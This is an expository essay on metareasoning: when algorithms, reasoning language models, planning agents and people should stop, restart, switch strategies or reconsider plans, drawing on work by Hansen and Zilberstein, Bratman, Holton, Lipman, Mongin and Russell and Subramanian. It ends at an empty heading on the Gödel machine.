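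Some checks are hard no matter how much computation is spent on them. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Hansen and Zilberstein point out that a tour's length alone does not show how good it is, because the shortest possible tour may be 100 for one set of cities and 250 for another. A tour of 260 would be poor in the first case and excellent in the second. Finding the shortest length requires solving the problem, so the program's monitor has to rely on estimates or bounds.

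Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2021), in *Learning When to Quit*, faced the same difficulty with robots that plan their movements. They trained a neural network to predict the length of the best path from an image of the robot's surroundings. A rule for quitting can then compare the current path's length with that prediction.

### Where the profile comes from

Compiling a performance profile can require solving more than a thousand sample problems to completion, which could take days or weeks for complex problems. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) describes a monitor that needs no sample problems. The monitor records how the answer to the current problem has improved so far, fits a curve to that record and extrapolates it. It lets the algorithm continue as long as some point on the extrapolated curve has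 a higher predicted utility than stopping now.

They compared this with Hansen and Zilberstein's method on five sizes of travelling salesman problem. The fitted curve lost between 1.1% and 1.6% of the best achievable utility, and the stored profile lost between 1.8% and 3.7%. Looking only one step ahead lost far more with either forecast, 14% to 37% with the fitted curve and 34% to 57% with the stored profile. So the short lookahead reduced utility much more here than the choice of forecast did.

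A stored policy with a proof of optimality can do worse than a fitted curve because the proof assumes that the profile describes the algorithm exactly. A stored profile is an average over many problems, sorts quality and time into a few coarse bins, and reflects the computer's speed when it was compiled. The gap was larger in a test where a simulated robot planned a safe path. On a map of a coal mine, the fitted curve achieved a utility of 87.9 and the stored policy 56.0. Path quality had diminishing returns, so one-step lookahead with the fitted curve came close, at 86.7.

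### Stopping a language model

*Reasoning models* are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They are roughly anytime algorithms, because someone can interrupt them at any step and ask for an answer. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, did this to a model that was working out how old the elder of two people will be in ten years, given that their ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens.

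| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if interrupted | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The correct answer is 109, so the second half of the reasoning did not change the answer. But a rule that stopped once two consecutive answers agreed would have stopped at 128 tokens with 99, which is the elder's present age.

Each provisional answer is a check in Hansen and Zilberstein's sense, and Dong and colleagues calculate its cost. If the computer running the model keeps the earlier reasoning in memory, a check adds only the four or five tokens of the answer. Otherwise the user has to send the whole chain again, once to get the provisional answer and once more to resume the reasoning. If input tokens cost a quarter as much as output tokens, then by their formula, checking at each point in the table and stopping at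 768 tokens would cost as much as about 1,630 output tokens, not counting the question. Letting the model finish would cost as much as 1,065, and cutting it off at 512 with a single request for an answer would cost as much as about 645.

A fixed limit can compete with a rule that monitors the reasoning. Dong and colleagues compared the two on 15 combinations of model and test. Their learned rule is a small statistical classifier that uses signs such as the model's confidence, how long the provisional answer has stayed the same, and how often words like "wait" appear in the reasoning. They tuned both methods so that, with high confidence, early stopping would spoil the answers to at most 5% of the questions. When the checks took little compute, the learned rule saved 22.7% of the tokens on average and the fixed limit saved 20.5%.

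The savings varied widely between tasks. With the model Qwen3-32B, the learned rule saved 50.6% on school arithmetic and the fixed limit saved 33.6%. On multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, the learned rule saved 19.2% and the fixed limit saved 33.4%. Neither method stayed as accurate on new material. When Dong and colleagues tuned rules on one test and used them on another, the rules spoiled more than 5% of the questions in 18 of 44 pairs of tests. The researchers had to retune the rules to bring the errors back down.

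Reasoning models also depart from the original definition of an anytime algorithm, because their answers can get worse with more time. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models often reach the correct answer, keep reasoning and then abandon it, usually because their logic drifts or they reinterpret an image, and only rarely because of an arithmetic error. Stopping at the ideal point would have improved accuracy a great deal, but shorter chains alone did not reduce these losses. For such a model, when to stop matters even if there is no need to save time.

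A model can also learn the stopping rule itself. *Settle* (2026) trains a model when to write its end-of-reasoning token, the marker it writes before answering. The training examples come from the model's finished chains, where points after which the provisional answer no longer changes are labeled as places to stop and earlier points as places to continue. On the age problem, the model would learn to stop at 512 tokens and to continue at 128. Once trained, it doesn't need provisional answers to determine when to stop, because it writes the marker like any other token.

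### A schedule that ignores the task

Some search programs, called *Las Vegas algorithms*, make random choices and always give a correct answer when they finish, but their running times vary widely. Suppose such a program finishes in 4 seconds with probability 0.1 and otherwise needs 10,000 seconds. If left to run, it takes about 9,000 seconds on average. Someone who knew these figures would stop any run that hasn't finished after 4 seconds and start again with fresh random choices, reducing the average to 40 seconds.

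Without the figures there is no obvious point at which to give up. In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman published a list of running times that works for every such program:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

After every two runs of the same length, the program does one run of twice that length. It runs for one unit of time, restarts and runs for one unit again, then restarts and runs for two, and so on until a run succeeds.

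Let ℓ* be the lowest expected total time that any restart schedule could achieve if its designer knew the exact probability of every running time. In the example, ℓ* is 40 seconds. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that the expected total time under their list is at most *c* · ℓ* · (1 + log ℓ*), where the constant *c* is the same for every Las Vegas algorithm. They also proved that no single list can remove the logarithm for all such algorithms. The theorem requires the runs to be independent and to have the same running-time probabilities.

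The list works because it divides time evenly among lengths. After the first seven runs, it has spent 4 units of time on each of the lengths 1, 2 and 4. If one of these lengths is close to the ideal, running the others as well multiplies the total time by roughly the number of lengths tried, which grows only as the logarithm of the time. In the example, with units of one second, the list takes about 118 seconds on average, which is three times the ideal and about one seventy-sixth of the time without restarts.

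The switching mechanism here is a counter and a list. It has no model of the program, checks only whether the program has succeeded, and would restart at the same moments on a scheduling problem as on a logic puzzle. Three mathematicians worked out its guarantee beforehand, much as Hansen and Zilberstein's table is calculated before the run starts. An agent can therefore switch well without deliberating at run time, though the list itself can hardly be called an optimizer.

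A restart schedule can also be based on partial knowledge of a program. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* gives methods for computing a nearly optimal schedule from known running times, for learning one from training problems, and for adjusting it as new problems arrive. The advantage of these methods over the universal list depends on how closely the new problems resemble the old ones.

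### Running several algorithms at once

An *algorithm portfolio* alternates between different algorithms, whereas restarting makes another attempt of the same kind. Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997), in *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*, took the idea from the economics of risk, where an investor holds several assets because no one can tell which will do badly. Gomes and Selman (1997), in *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, tested portfolios on hard search problems, running the algorithms in parallel or interleaving them on one processor, and identified conditions under which a portfolio is much faster than the best traditional methods.

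Suppose one algorithm solves half of all problems in 2 seconds and the rest in 100, while another takes 100 seconds on the first half and 2 on the rest. Either alone takes 51 seconds on average. A program that alternates between them every second always finishes within 4 seconds. Some of its switches are to the slower algorithm, and it may interrupt one that is about to succeed, but it needs no information about which algorithm is faster on a given problem.

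An agent that could recognize the type of problem would pick the right algorithm at once and finish in 2 seconds. With two algorithms, this saves at most 2 seconds over taking turns, and recognizing the type might take longer. With ten algorithms, each fast on a different tenth of the problems, taking turns could use up to 20 seconds, while choosing correctly would still take 2. *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?* compared choosing one algorithm with running several in parallel on shared hardware, where the algorithms slow one another down. Choosing one was worth it, especially when there were many algorithms to choose from.

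## Commitment to a plan and its reconsideration

An algorithm portfolio loses little by changing algorithms every second, because each algorithm can resume where it stopped. Plans are usually harder to suspend and resume. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday may have promised to meet a friend that afternoon and asked a spouse to wait at the airport, so reconsidering the flight means reconsidering those arrangements too. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention around this. His *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons for planning ahead instead of deciding everything at the last moment. Deliberation takes time, which people often lack when they must act, and people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. A plan that someone keeps reconsidering neither saves time nor helps people coordinate. By default, then, people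 should not reconsider their plans, sometimes even after learning something new.

A closed plan also leaves less to think about. The traveller still has to get to the airport, but an afternoon limousine would clash with meeting the friend, so only a taxi and a bus are left to compare.

### A filter and its override

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this idea into a design for an artificial agent. The agent finds new options by working out how to carry out a plan or by noticing a change in its surroundings. A *compatibility filter* checks each option against the agent's existing plans and normally passes only those that fit on to deliberation. A second component, the *filter override*, lists conditions under which a clashing option gets through anyway. The agent then suspends the part of its plan that conflicts with the new option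 and weighs the two against each other, and it may still decide to keep the plan.

The filter must take much less computation than deliberation, so it may be crude. For example, it could check only whether two actions overlap in time, and it may sometimes pass an option that conflicts with the plan or block one that fits. It also blocks fewer options when plans leave details open. A plan to buy a book conflicts with spending all one's cash at lunch only if the plan already includes paying for the book in cash.

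Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display by replacing its picture tube, and brings a new tube.

| What Rosie finds | Does it reopen the plan? | What deliberation shows, or would have shown | Was that the right policy here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Yes | Turning it up is far cheaper | Yes |
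| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but working this out takes longer than it is worth | No |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Yes | Replacement is still better | No |
| A spare tube of another kind, which is worse | No | The original plan is better | Yes |
| A spare tube that is slightly better and easy to compare | No | The spare is worth the switch | No |
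| A spare tube that is slightly better, when comparing would displace important work | No | The spare is better, but not by enough to justify the comparison | Yes |

Bratman and colleagues call Rosie *cautious* when it reconsiders its plan because of a conflicting option, and *bold* when it does not. No setting of the override avoids all the mistakes in the table. If picture tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever an alternative to replacement turns up, although this wastes time when the old tube is nearly worn out. A stricter override would waste less time but miss more savings. Bratman and colleagues add that an agent that deliberated only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change might as well skip it and switch.

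In this design, the designer sets the conditions that trigger the override, but the design doesn't specify what they should be. A footnote suggests that the agent might eventually adjust them itself, making the override harder to trigger after too much fruitless deliberation and easier after too many missed opportunities.

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for testing such choices. A robot moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes to score points, while holes appear and disappear. The override lets the robot reconsider only if a new hole is worth more than its current target by at least a set margin. With a margin of 3, a robot heading for a 5-point hole would ignore a 7-point hole but reconsider for a 9-point one.

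The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani objects that this rule is too closely tied to one task. For example, a robot that needs only two more points to reach a target total should consider a 2-point hole next to it, even if it is heading for a 5-point hole. Comparing the overall desirability of the two options would solve this problem, but that comparison is most of deliberation, so the override would no longer save effort. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), Cariani proposes that the agent compare options only on features it can know with almost no effort, such as points and distance, and reconsider if the new option is much better on any one of them. Someone still has to choose a threshold for each feature, and Cariani has not yet tested the rule in simulations.

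### Bold and cautious agents

In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran experiments in a simplified Tileworld in which the clock, rather than an override, determined when agents reconsidered their plans. As Cariani describes them, the cautious agent reconsidered at every tick, the bold agent reconsidered only after finishing its current plan, and agents in between reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time reconsidering its plans, and the cautious agent did best when the world changed very fast.

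In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge repeated this kind of comparison and added an agent that chooses for itself when to reconsider. They used a 20-by-20 grid on which an agent earned 10 points for each hole it reached. They varied *dynamism* (how fast the world runs compared with the agent) and the number of time steps needed to make a plan. They measured an agent's *effectiveness* as its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

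Their third agent, which they call adaptive, applies Russell and Wefald's idea of treating deliberation as an action with an estimated value. Its default is to take the next step of its plan, and it has only one computation to consider, which is to deliberate again. The agent knows how fast holes appear on average, but not when or where. It continues with its plan as long as

distance to the intended hole < average distance to a cell ÷ estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated

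Suppose the intended hole is 12 steps away, the average distance is 9, and a new hole appears about every three steps. After three steps the agent has 9 steps to go and expects that one new hole has appeared. The two sides are now equal, so it reconsiders. If holes appeared only every six steps, it would walk to its target without reconsidering.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was more effective than the bold and cautious agents at every level of dynamism. The bold agent beat the cautious one up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that. If holes' lifetimes are measured in the world's steps, a hole at that dynamism lasts 9 to 34 of the agent's moves, on a grid that takes up to 19 moves to cross. The bold agent's lead in slowly changing worlds is odd, because replanning took the cautious agent no time. Schut and Wooldridge offer only the intuition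 that an agent should stick with its plan if the world is unlikely to change.

Increasing the planning time to four time steps hurt the cautious agent most. It planned again before every move, so it needed 50 time steps to reach a hole ten moves away, while the bold agent needed 14. The adaptive agent was now only about as effective as the bold agent, though it made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge count the reduction in moves as an improvement, but effectiveness does not penalize moves, so making fewer of them is a gain only in tasks where moves use up something of value.

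They also found that the adaptive agent reconsidered more readily when planning took longer, and explain that more can happen in the world while the agent plans. One would also expect slow planning to make the agent more reluctant to start, which would reduce reconsideration. Their general model subtracts a penalty for time spent deliberating, but the rule they tested in Tileworld does not.

Cariani doubts that the rule amounts to reasoning about reasoning, since the agent only runs a simple test on its surroundings. He also objects that the rule ignores how much the holes are worth, although in these experiments they were all worth the same. His first point seems right about what the agent does at run time. The designers drew on the theory of the value of computation to arrive at the rule, and the agent then compares two numbers. The agent could not adapt if holes began to appear at a different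 rate, because the designers gave it fixed figures for how the world changes.

### Reconsidering when stuck

All these agents need some rule for when to stop and think. In the Soar architecture, which Allen Newell and colleagues developed as a general problem solver, an agent stops to think when it cannot choose its next step. *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) describes how this happens. Every rule in long-term memory that matches the current situation contributes preferences about which *operator* (a possible next step) to apply. Soar then tries to combine these preferences into a choice. If it cannot, it has reached an *impasse* and automatically takes on the subgoal of resolving it.

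One of Soar's test problems was the Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a small frame to put them in order. If two slides are possible and Soar has no rule for preferring either, it reaches an impasse, and its subgoal is then to choose between them. It can simulate each slide to see where that slide leads. If the simulation gives Soar a reason to prefer one, the impasse ends and Soar returns to the puzzle.

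This removes the need for a separate threshold, because the agent thinks further whenever it reaches an impasse, meaning it lacks an answer. But an agent that clearly prefers a bad strategy reaches no impasse, and will continue until some rule changes its preferences. An agent at an impasse may also think for a long time about a choice that hardly matters. Schut and Wooldridge point out that Soar cannot reason with uncertainty and that its model of computation has no way to trade accuracy for time. Soar therefore cannot assess whether resolving an impasse is worth the delay.

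### Keeping a plan one would drop on reflection

Any agent that does not constantly reconsider will sometimes carry out a plan that it would have dropped if it had stopped to think. Donald Davidson's view of intention leaves little room for this to be rational. He compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given present beliefs, and he saw no general reason to act on the intention if those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

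Bratman replies that this overlooks the drawbacks of reconsidering, including the risk of upsetting other plans. He adds that people rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider. Someone who arrives at a theatre and finds that tickets cost more than expected will usually act out of habit, whether they go in or stop to think again. Bratman judges such habits by how well they help people get what they want in the long run. A habit of keeping plans saves thought and makes a person easier to coordinate with, since friends are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who reliably turns up. Bratman argues that if the habit is reasonable, following it is reasonable too, even when reflection would have led to a better choice.

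The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had raised the same kind of problem for moral theories. He argued that if good consequences are the only reason to have a rule, it is "superstitious rule-worship" to obey it when one can see that breaking it would have better consequences. Bratman accepts this and limits his claim. He holds that people must reconsider a plan when it is obvious to them that changing it would be worth the trouble of rethinking, unless they have a special reason to distrust their own judgement. His defence therefore covers only people who have not noticed that they should switch.

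Richard Holton draws nearly the same distinction in *Strength of Will* (2009). He holds that it is irrational to reconsider a resolution, conclude that one should revise it, and then not revise it. But he thinks it can be rational not to reconsider, even if reconsidering would have led to that conclusion. In one of his examples, a ship's commander knows only that an attack is coming from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. Calculating the exact position would allow the ship to respond with a single missile. The commander instead decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the time comes, because other attacks will soon need attention.

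The ship is an easy case, because the calculation takes time that the commander needs for something else. Temptation is harder, because reconsidering may take only a moment. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton describes resolutions as intentions that people form partly to defeat desires they expect to have later. He imagines a young, healthy smoker who wants to give up soon. No single cigarette will do her much harm, and this morning's would give her real pleasure. She has no reason to refuse it if she has resolved to stop next week, but refusing it seems reasonable if she has resolved to stop today. The only difference is the resolution, so she appears to have created a reason for acting just by deciding to act. Bratman calls this *bootstrapping* and thinks it unacceptable, because it would let people make any action reasonable by intending it.

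This is probably the most serious objection to non-reconsideration, since saving time justifies the commander's decision but not the smoker's. Holton considers the reply that resolutions are a special case, because breaking one weakens a person's willpower and confidence in keeping others. His distinction between reconsidering and revising offers another reply. The smoker can refuse to start weighing the pleasure of the cigarette, so she does not need to treat her resolution as an extra reason against it. The best reason for her to refuse seems to be that a craving distorts judgement, which is the kind of reason for distrust that Bratman allows. This answers the objection only if her judgement is worse in the morning than it was when she resolved to quit.

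Other critics question whether a resolution could protect anyone in this way. On Holton's later account, a resolution consists of an intention to act and a second intention about the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) develops the objection that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) adds that temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that the reasons for keeping the second intention will be too weak. These objections concern whether the mechanism works, so they could succeed even if it is rational not to reconsider.

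A puzzle by Gregory Kavka shows the effect of Bratman's limit most clearly. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, truly intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes brief sickness but no lasting harm, and the money arrives in the morning. By the afternoon there is no longer any reason to drink, and someone who foresees this will find it hard to form the intention. Edward McClennen argues that a policy of sticking to such plans leaves people better off, so a rational person would adopt it, win the money and drink. Bratman disagrees, because by the afternoon it is obvious that drinking would bring only sickness. Holton is more sympathetic to drinking, and asks how people would bring up children if such offers were common. Parents already teach children not to reconsider what to do once they have made a promise.

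Bratman suggests that engineers can choose an artificial agent's strategy for reconsidering plans based on its long-run results and build it in, without having to justify each action to themselves when the time comes. If offers like the billionaire's were common enough, they might do best to build an agent that drinks the toxin, even though Bratman thinks a reflective person should refuse to drink it.

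## The regress of deciding how to decide

Engineers who build in an agent's strategy for reconsidering plans, as Bratman suggests, must first compare candidate strategies and decide how many to compare and how long to test each one. An agent that chooses its own strategies has the same problem and usually less time. Each decision about how to decide seems to require an earlier one, which leads to an infinite regress.

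### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Choosing well among strategies takes computation.
2. There are many ways to do that computation, and choosing well among them takes more computation. The same goes for every further choice of this kind.
3. A finite agent can make only finitely many such choices before it acts.
4. So at least one rule that guides the agent's choices is a rule it did not choose in this way.

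The updating agent with methods A and B, for example, compares two probabilities after each failure, but it never compared its policy with the counting agent's. Updating saves 1.1 tries per task on average. If finding that out took as much effort as five tries, it would be worthwhile for an agent with 100 such tasks ahead and wasteful for an agent with one. An agent that did not know how many tasks lay ahead would have to estimate the number, and decide how carefully to do so.

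The conclusion is fairly weak, since it allows that the unchosen rule may be a good one, that the agent may examine it later, and that someone else may have chosen it with care. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a stronger conclusion in 1949. He argued that if an act is intelligent only because intelligent planning came before it, then the planning needs earlier planning, and so on without end, which makes the theory absurd. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that an infinite sequence is not in itself an objection. Game theorists assume that all players know the rules, know that the others know them, and so on forever, but they can restate this assumption without mentioning infinity. For Mongin, a regress is harmless if the recommendations are the same from some level onwards, and vicious if they keep changing.

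### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman looks for a level at which the regress stops. In one of his examples, an agent gets $100 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it gets nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. Whether the number is prime follows from what the agent already knows, as with Savage's digit of pi, but the agent has to treat it as uncertain.

At first the agent has two options, 0 and 1. It could also test the number on a computer before choosing, so an economist modelling the agent adds every such procedure to the list of options. But the agent may not know how long a test takes, or whether its computer can run one. The economist adds this uncertainty to the model, along with ways to reduce it, such as buying a book of algorithms. These options bring new uncertainty, so the list grows again.

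In general the list is still incomplete after infinitely many rounds numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A procedure that uses a computation from round 1, then one from round 2, then one from round 3, and so on forever, is not on the list for any of these rounds. The economist therefore adds it and continues with rounds numbered by *transfinite ordinals*, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. Lipman proved that the list eventually stops growing. One procedure can produce only so many different histories of results, so in a long enough sequence, each procedure uses only computations from rounds before some point in the sequence. Lipman also has to limit how much a single computation can reveal, because otherwise there would always be more procedures than the model's description of uncertainty could cover.

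Once the list stops growing, it includes every way the agent could reduce its uncertainty, and the model covers the agent's uncertainty about every option. Lipman argues that the agent must then choose whatever it perceives as best, because nothing else would explain its choice. Economists can therefore assume, without contradiction, that an agent with limited rationality uses an "optimal" procedure.

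The economist, not the agent, works through these rounds, and the proof gives no method for constructing the final list. Lipman also takes the agent's perceptions as given. He describes them as gut-level, and they can be badly wrong. For example, an agent convinced that every test for primes takes a year would choose without testing and still count as optimal. Lipman has shown that the economist's assumption is consistent, but the fourth step of the argument still stands, because the agent did not choose the perceptions that guide it. He also notes that no procedure in the model can resolve uncertainty about itself.

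### A regress that never settles

Mongin gives an example in which the recommendations keep changing. A firm's best output depends on the wage. Say it is 100 units when the wage is low and 60 when it is high. The firm's programmers, who are also paid this wage, write the rule that sets output, and a rule with more distinct outputs costs more to write.

When the wage is low, the rule "100 if low, 60 if high" gives the right output, but "always 100" gives the same output with less calculation, so the firm should choose that rule instead. When the wage is high, it should choose "always 60". This advice is itself a policy with two possible results, and it takes more calculation than the policy "choose 'always 100'", which does just as well while the wage is low. The same reasoning favors a simpler policy at every later level. The regress would settle only if the best output were the same at both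 wages.

Mongin concludes that optimization can lack what he calls *reflective coherence*. A principle has this property if applying it to the situation alone gives the same result as applying it both to the situation and to one's own use of the principle. He presents his case as an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and acknowledges that the result depends on the wage affecting costs at every level.

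The example is less damaging than it looks because, if all constant rules cost the same, the firm should produce 100 units at every level. The regress changes only how the firm should arrive at that number.

One reply to Mongin is that every decision principle leads to a regress, so optimization is no worse than the others. He answers with a routine that optimizes up to a certain level and, at every higher level, keeps the rule from the level below. The routine is built to settle on a rule, though Mongin admits that it may be grossly inefficient. Reflective coherence is therefore not enough to tell a good stopping point from a bad one. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, adds that Mongin's firm reaches a solution only if its procedure gives the same answer in all circumstances, and that such procedures are usually irrational because they ignore evidence.

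### What makes stopping rational

The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that at some level an agent should stop deliberating and take a satisfactory option. Thorstad objects that this strategy, called satisficing, needs an aspiration level (a standard for what counts as satisfactory), an order in which to search the options, and a way to adjust the aspiration level. People often deliberate about all three, so the regress continues.

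Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. Someone saving for retirement has to settle on an amount, a way of working out the amount, and perhaps a way of choosing among such methods. An amount is rational if no other amount has higher expected utility. The same standard applies to methods, taking into account the effort each requires. Each problem has its own solution, so nobody needs to solve the whole series at once. Thorstad thinks people probably face only the first few levels, because they cannot act on considerations at, say, the twelfth. They also don't need an elaborate picture of those levels, since feelings of ease or doubt may be enough to guide them from one method to another.

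On this view, a rational method can lead to an irrational answer. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Someone who double-checked every easy sum would waste a lot of effort, so it can be rational to let a quick answer stand even when it is wrong. Bratman would call an act reasonable if it came from a reasonable habit of not reconsidering, whereas Thorstad would assess the habit and the act separately.

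This removes one source of the regress, because a method can be rational without coming from rational deliberation, as long as it is the best one available. But the agent may be unable to tell whether it is. Two agents could stop after the same quick check, one rightly and one wrongly, without either noticing a difference. *Metanormative regress* (2024) defends a similar position about norms. People who are unsure which basic principles to follow may also be unsure how to act on that uncertainty. To end this regress, it proposes that at least one norm applies to everyone regardless of what they believe.

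Loui (1989), in *Defeasible Decisions*, accepts that the highest level of reasoning will not be optimal. He treats each analysis of a decision as an argument that a fuller analysis can defeat. In his example, a professor considers renting an Alfa Romeo for a trip. Renting it is worth 10 if the department pays and −1 if not, and the chance that the department pays is 0.4, so the expected value is 3.4. An economy car is worth 2. But if the professor also considers how the department's chairman will react, the Alfa Romeo's values fall to 8 and −4, its expected value drops to 0.8, and the economy car is better. Considering the weather or colleagues' opinions could change the answer again.

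Loui questions whether an optimal stopping point makes sense, because one can always extend such an analysis. The agent acts on whichever argument is undefeated when time runs out. It may reason about its reasoning, but it doesn't have to, and "at some level, one has to take one's chances". A stricter condition would let the agent stop only if no further deliberation looked clearly better than acting. An agent could apply this condition quickly, but one that was bad at noticing reasons to continue would also meet it easily.

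### Choosing a program instead of a computation

Loui leaves the comparison of good and bad control strategies to work done beforehand. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, made this kind of advance work the basis of a definition of rationality. They compare four standards:

| Standard | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Take the best action at every moment, as if thinking took no time |
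| Calculative rationality | Eventually find the action that was best when it started thinking |
| Metalevel rationality | Find the best combination of computations and action for each decision |
| *Bounded optimality* | Run the best program for its machine and environment |

A chess program could satisfy the calculative standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long over a move. Metalevel rationality deals with time at the object level, but finding the best computations also takes time. Russell and Subramanian argue that this problem has no solution as long as one looks at a single decision. One has to consider the program that produces all of the agent's decisions. Their definition is

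l_opt = argmax V(*l*, M, **E**), over all programs *l* that machine M can run

Here **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the average utility of the results when M runs *l* in them. A best program exists if the machine's memory is finite. For example, a chess computer with 8 megabytes can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score under tournament rules. That program is bounded optimal however it selects its moves, even if it doesn't reason about its own reasoning or contain a representation of the utility function.

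In a simple example, an agent has three procedures for choosing an action. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be 10 seconds away, the agent should run the 7-second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in those 10 seconds, that procedure is worth only 0.21 on average, because it often fails to finish. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is worth 0.25, and no other sequence does better. An agent with this program switches procedures after two seconds, but its designer made that decision.

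The definition avoids the regress because it refers to the best program without requiring anyone to find it by a best method. The regress can return for designers, who are also finite and have to decide how long to look for a better program. But they have the advantage of working before the deadline, and their work can improve many later decisions. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, point out that research on metareasoning usually describes the optimal solution and leaves open whether evolution, development or the agent itself finds it. Training can also find a good program, and Russell and Subramanian prove that in simple cases learning can come close to the optimum.

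Russell and Subramanian also describe a *universal program* for situations where the designer does not know how urgent the agent's decisions will be. It runs programs suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more units of time, much like the doubling scheme for contract algorithms. It does as well as a program designed for the actual time pressure if it runs on a machine that is faster by a constant factor. But in general it has no way to determine when to stop without information about how utility falls with time. They therefore add one more rule that the agent did not choose, which is to stop once an answer reaches a set quality, called the aspiration level.

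### Interrupted deliberation

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, object that metareasoning only restates the problem it is meant to solve. A metareasoning agent looks for the policy π that maximizes U(π) − C(π), where U(π) is the policy's utility and C(π) is the cost of working it out. But this difference is itself a utility, U′(π), and searching for the policy that maximizes it has costs that C leaves out. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot fully account for its own deliberation resources. They accept metareasoning as a useful technique but not as a formal theory of limited rationality.

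The objection shows that the two problems have the same form, but they can still differ in difficulty. If no policy can add more than 1 to the agent's utility and evaluating any policy subtracts 2, the agent should pick one without evaluating any, and it can work this out without a search. Because such easy cases exist, rough metareasoning can be useful even though exact metareasoning is generally at least as hard as the original problem.

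In Ortega and colleagues' alternative, the agent simply tries to maximize U until it unexpectedly runs out of resources. To an outside observer, it then looks like an agent that deliberately maximized U − C. In the formal model, the agent begins with a probability Q(*x*) of choosing each option *x*, and deliberation changes these to the probabilities P(*x*) that maximize

Σ P(*x*) U(*x*) − (1/α) Σ P(*x*) log [P(*x*)/Q(*x*)]

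The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from its starting probabilities, and α determines how far it can move. Suppose two options are worth 1 and 0 and the agent starts out equally likely to choose either. After deliberating, it chooses the better one with probability 0.88 if α is 2 and 0.99 if α is 5. An agent can behave like this by inspecting options in random order and accepting each with a probability that depends on its utility. Ortega and colleagues tried this on a million options and found that search effort rose roughly in proportion to α. The total number of options doesn't affect search effort as long as the mix of good and bad ones stays the same.

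In this account, the agent's circumstances stop its deliberation and set the value of α. This fits an agent facing an unexpected deadline, but it fits less well when an agent stops with time to spare, because something in the agent still determined when to stop.

### Interior and boundary

We can divide an agent's procedures into an *interior* and a *boundary*. The interior contains the procedures that the agent has tested against alternatives. The boundary is the outermost procedure, which the agent uses to test the others but has never tested. Suppose a hospital chooses treatments by running trials, and chooses trial designs by checking how often later trials confirm their results. If it has never compared this check with another method, the check is its boundary. The hospital could test the check, but only by using a further method, which would become the new boundary, and the testing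 would leave less money for patients.

The untested parts of an agent can be a *ceiling*, the fixed overall process within which everything else changes, or a *floor*, the quick basic operations that all its other thinking relies on. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the game of Go, the ceiling is the training procedure that adjusts the neural networks, and the floor is a network's immediate judgement of a position. A small error in the floor can distort every search that uses it.

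This distinction also applies to switching strategies. A mathematician's sudden sense that a proof is hopeless seems to come from the floor. It arrives too quickly to examine, but the mathematician can notice afterwards how often such feelings are right and gradually adjust how much to trust them. The way people learn from those successes and failures is closer to a ceiling, because they may be able to describe it but not easily change it. The two also mix in people, since a quick feeling can determine whether they review their habits at all.

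A designer may be able to justify a rule the agent cannot revise by proving a *regret bound*, which limits how much an agent can lose compared with the best policy in some class. In one possible design, a small fixed core is attached to a larger computer, treats that computer as part of its environment, and learns which programs are worth running on it. A regret bound for the core would then also cover its choices about what to compute. But the bound justifies the rule only for the environments and policies that the theorem covers. Someone has to choose those, and the agent cannot confirm from the theorem alone that its situation is among them.

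### The Gödel machine

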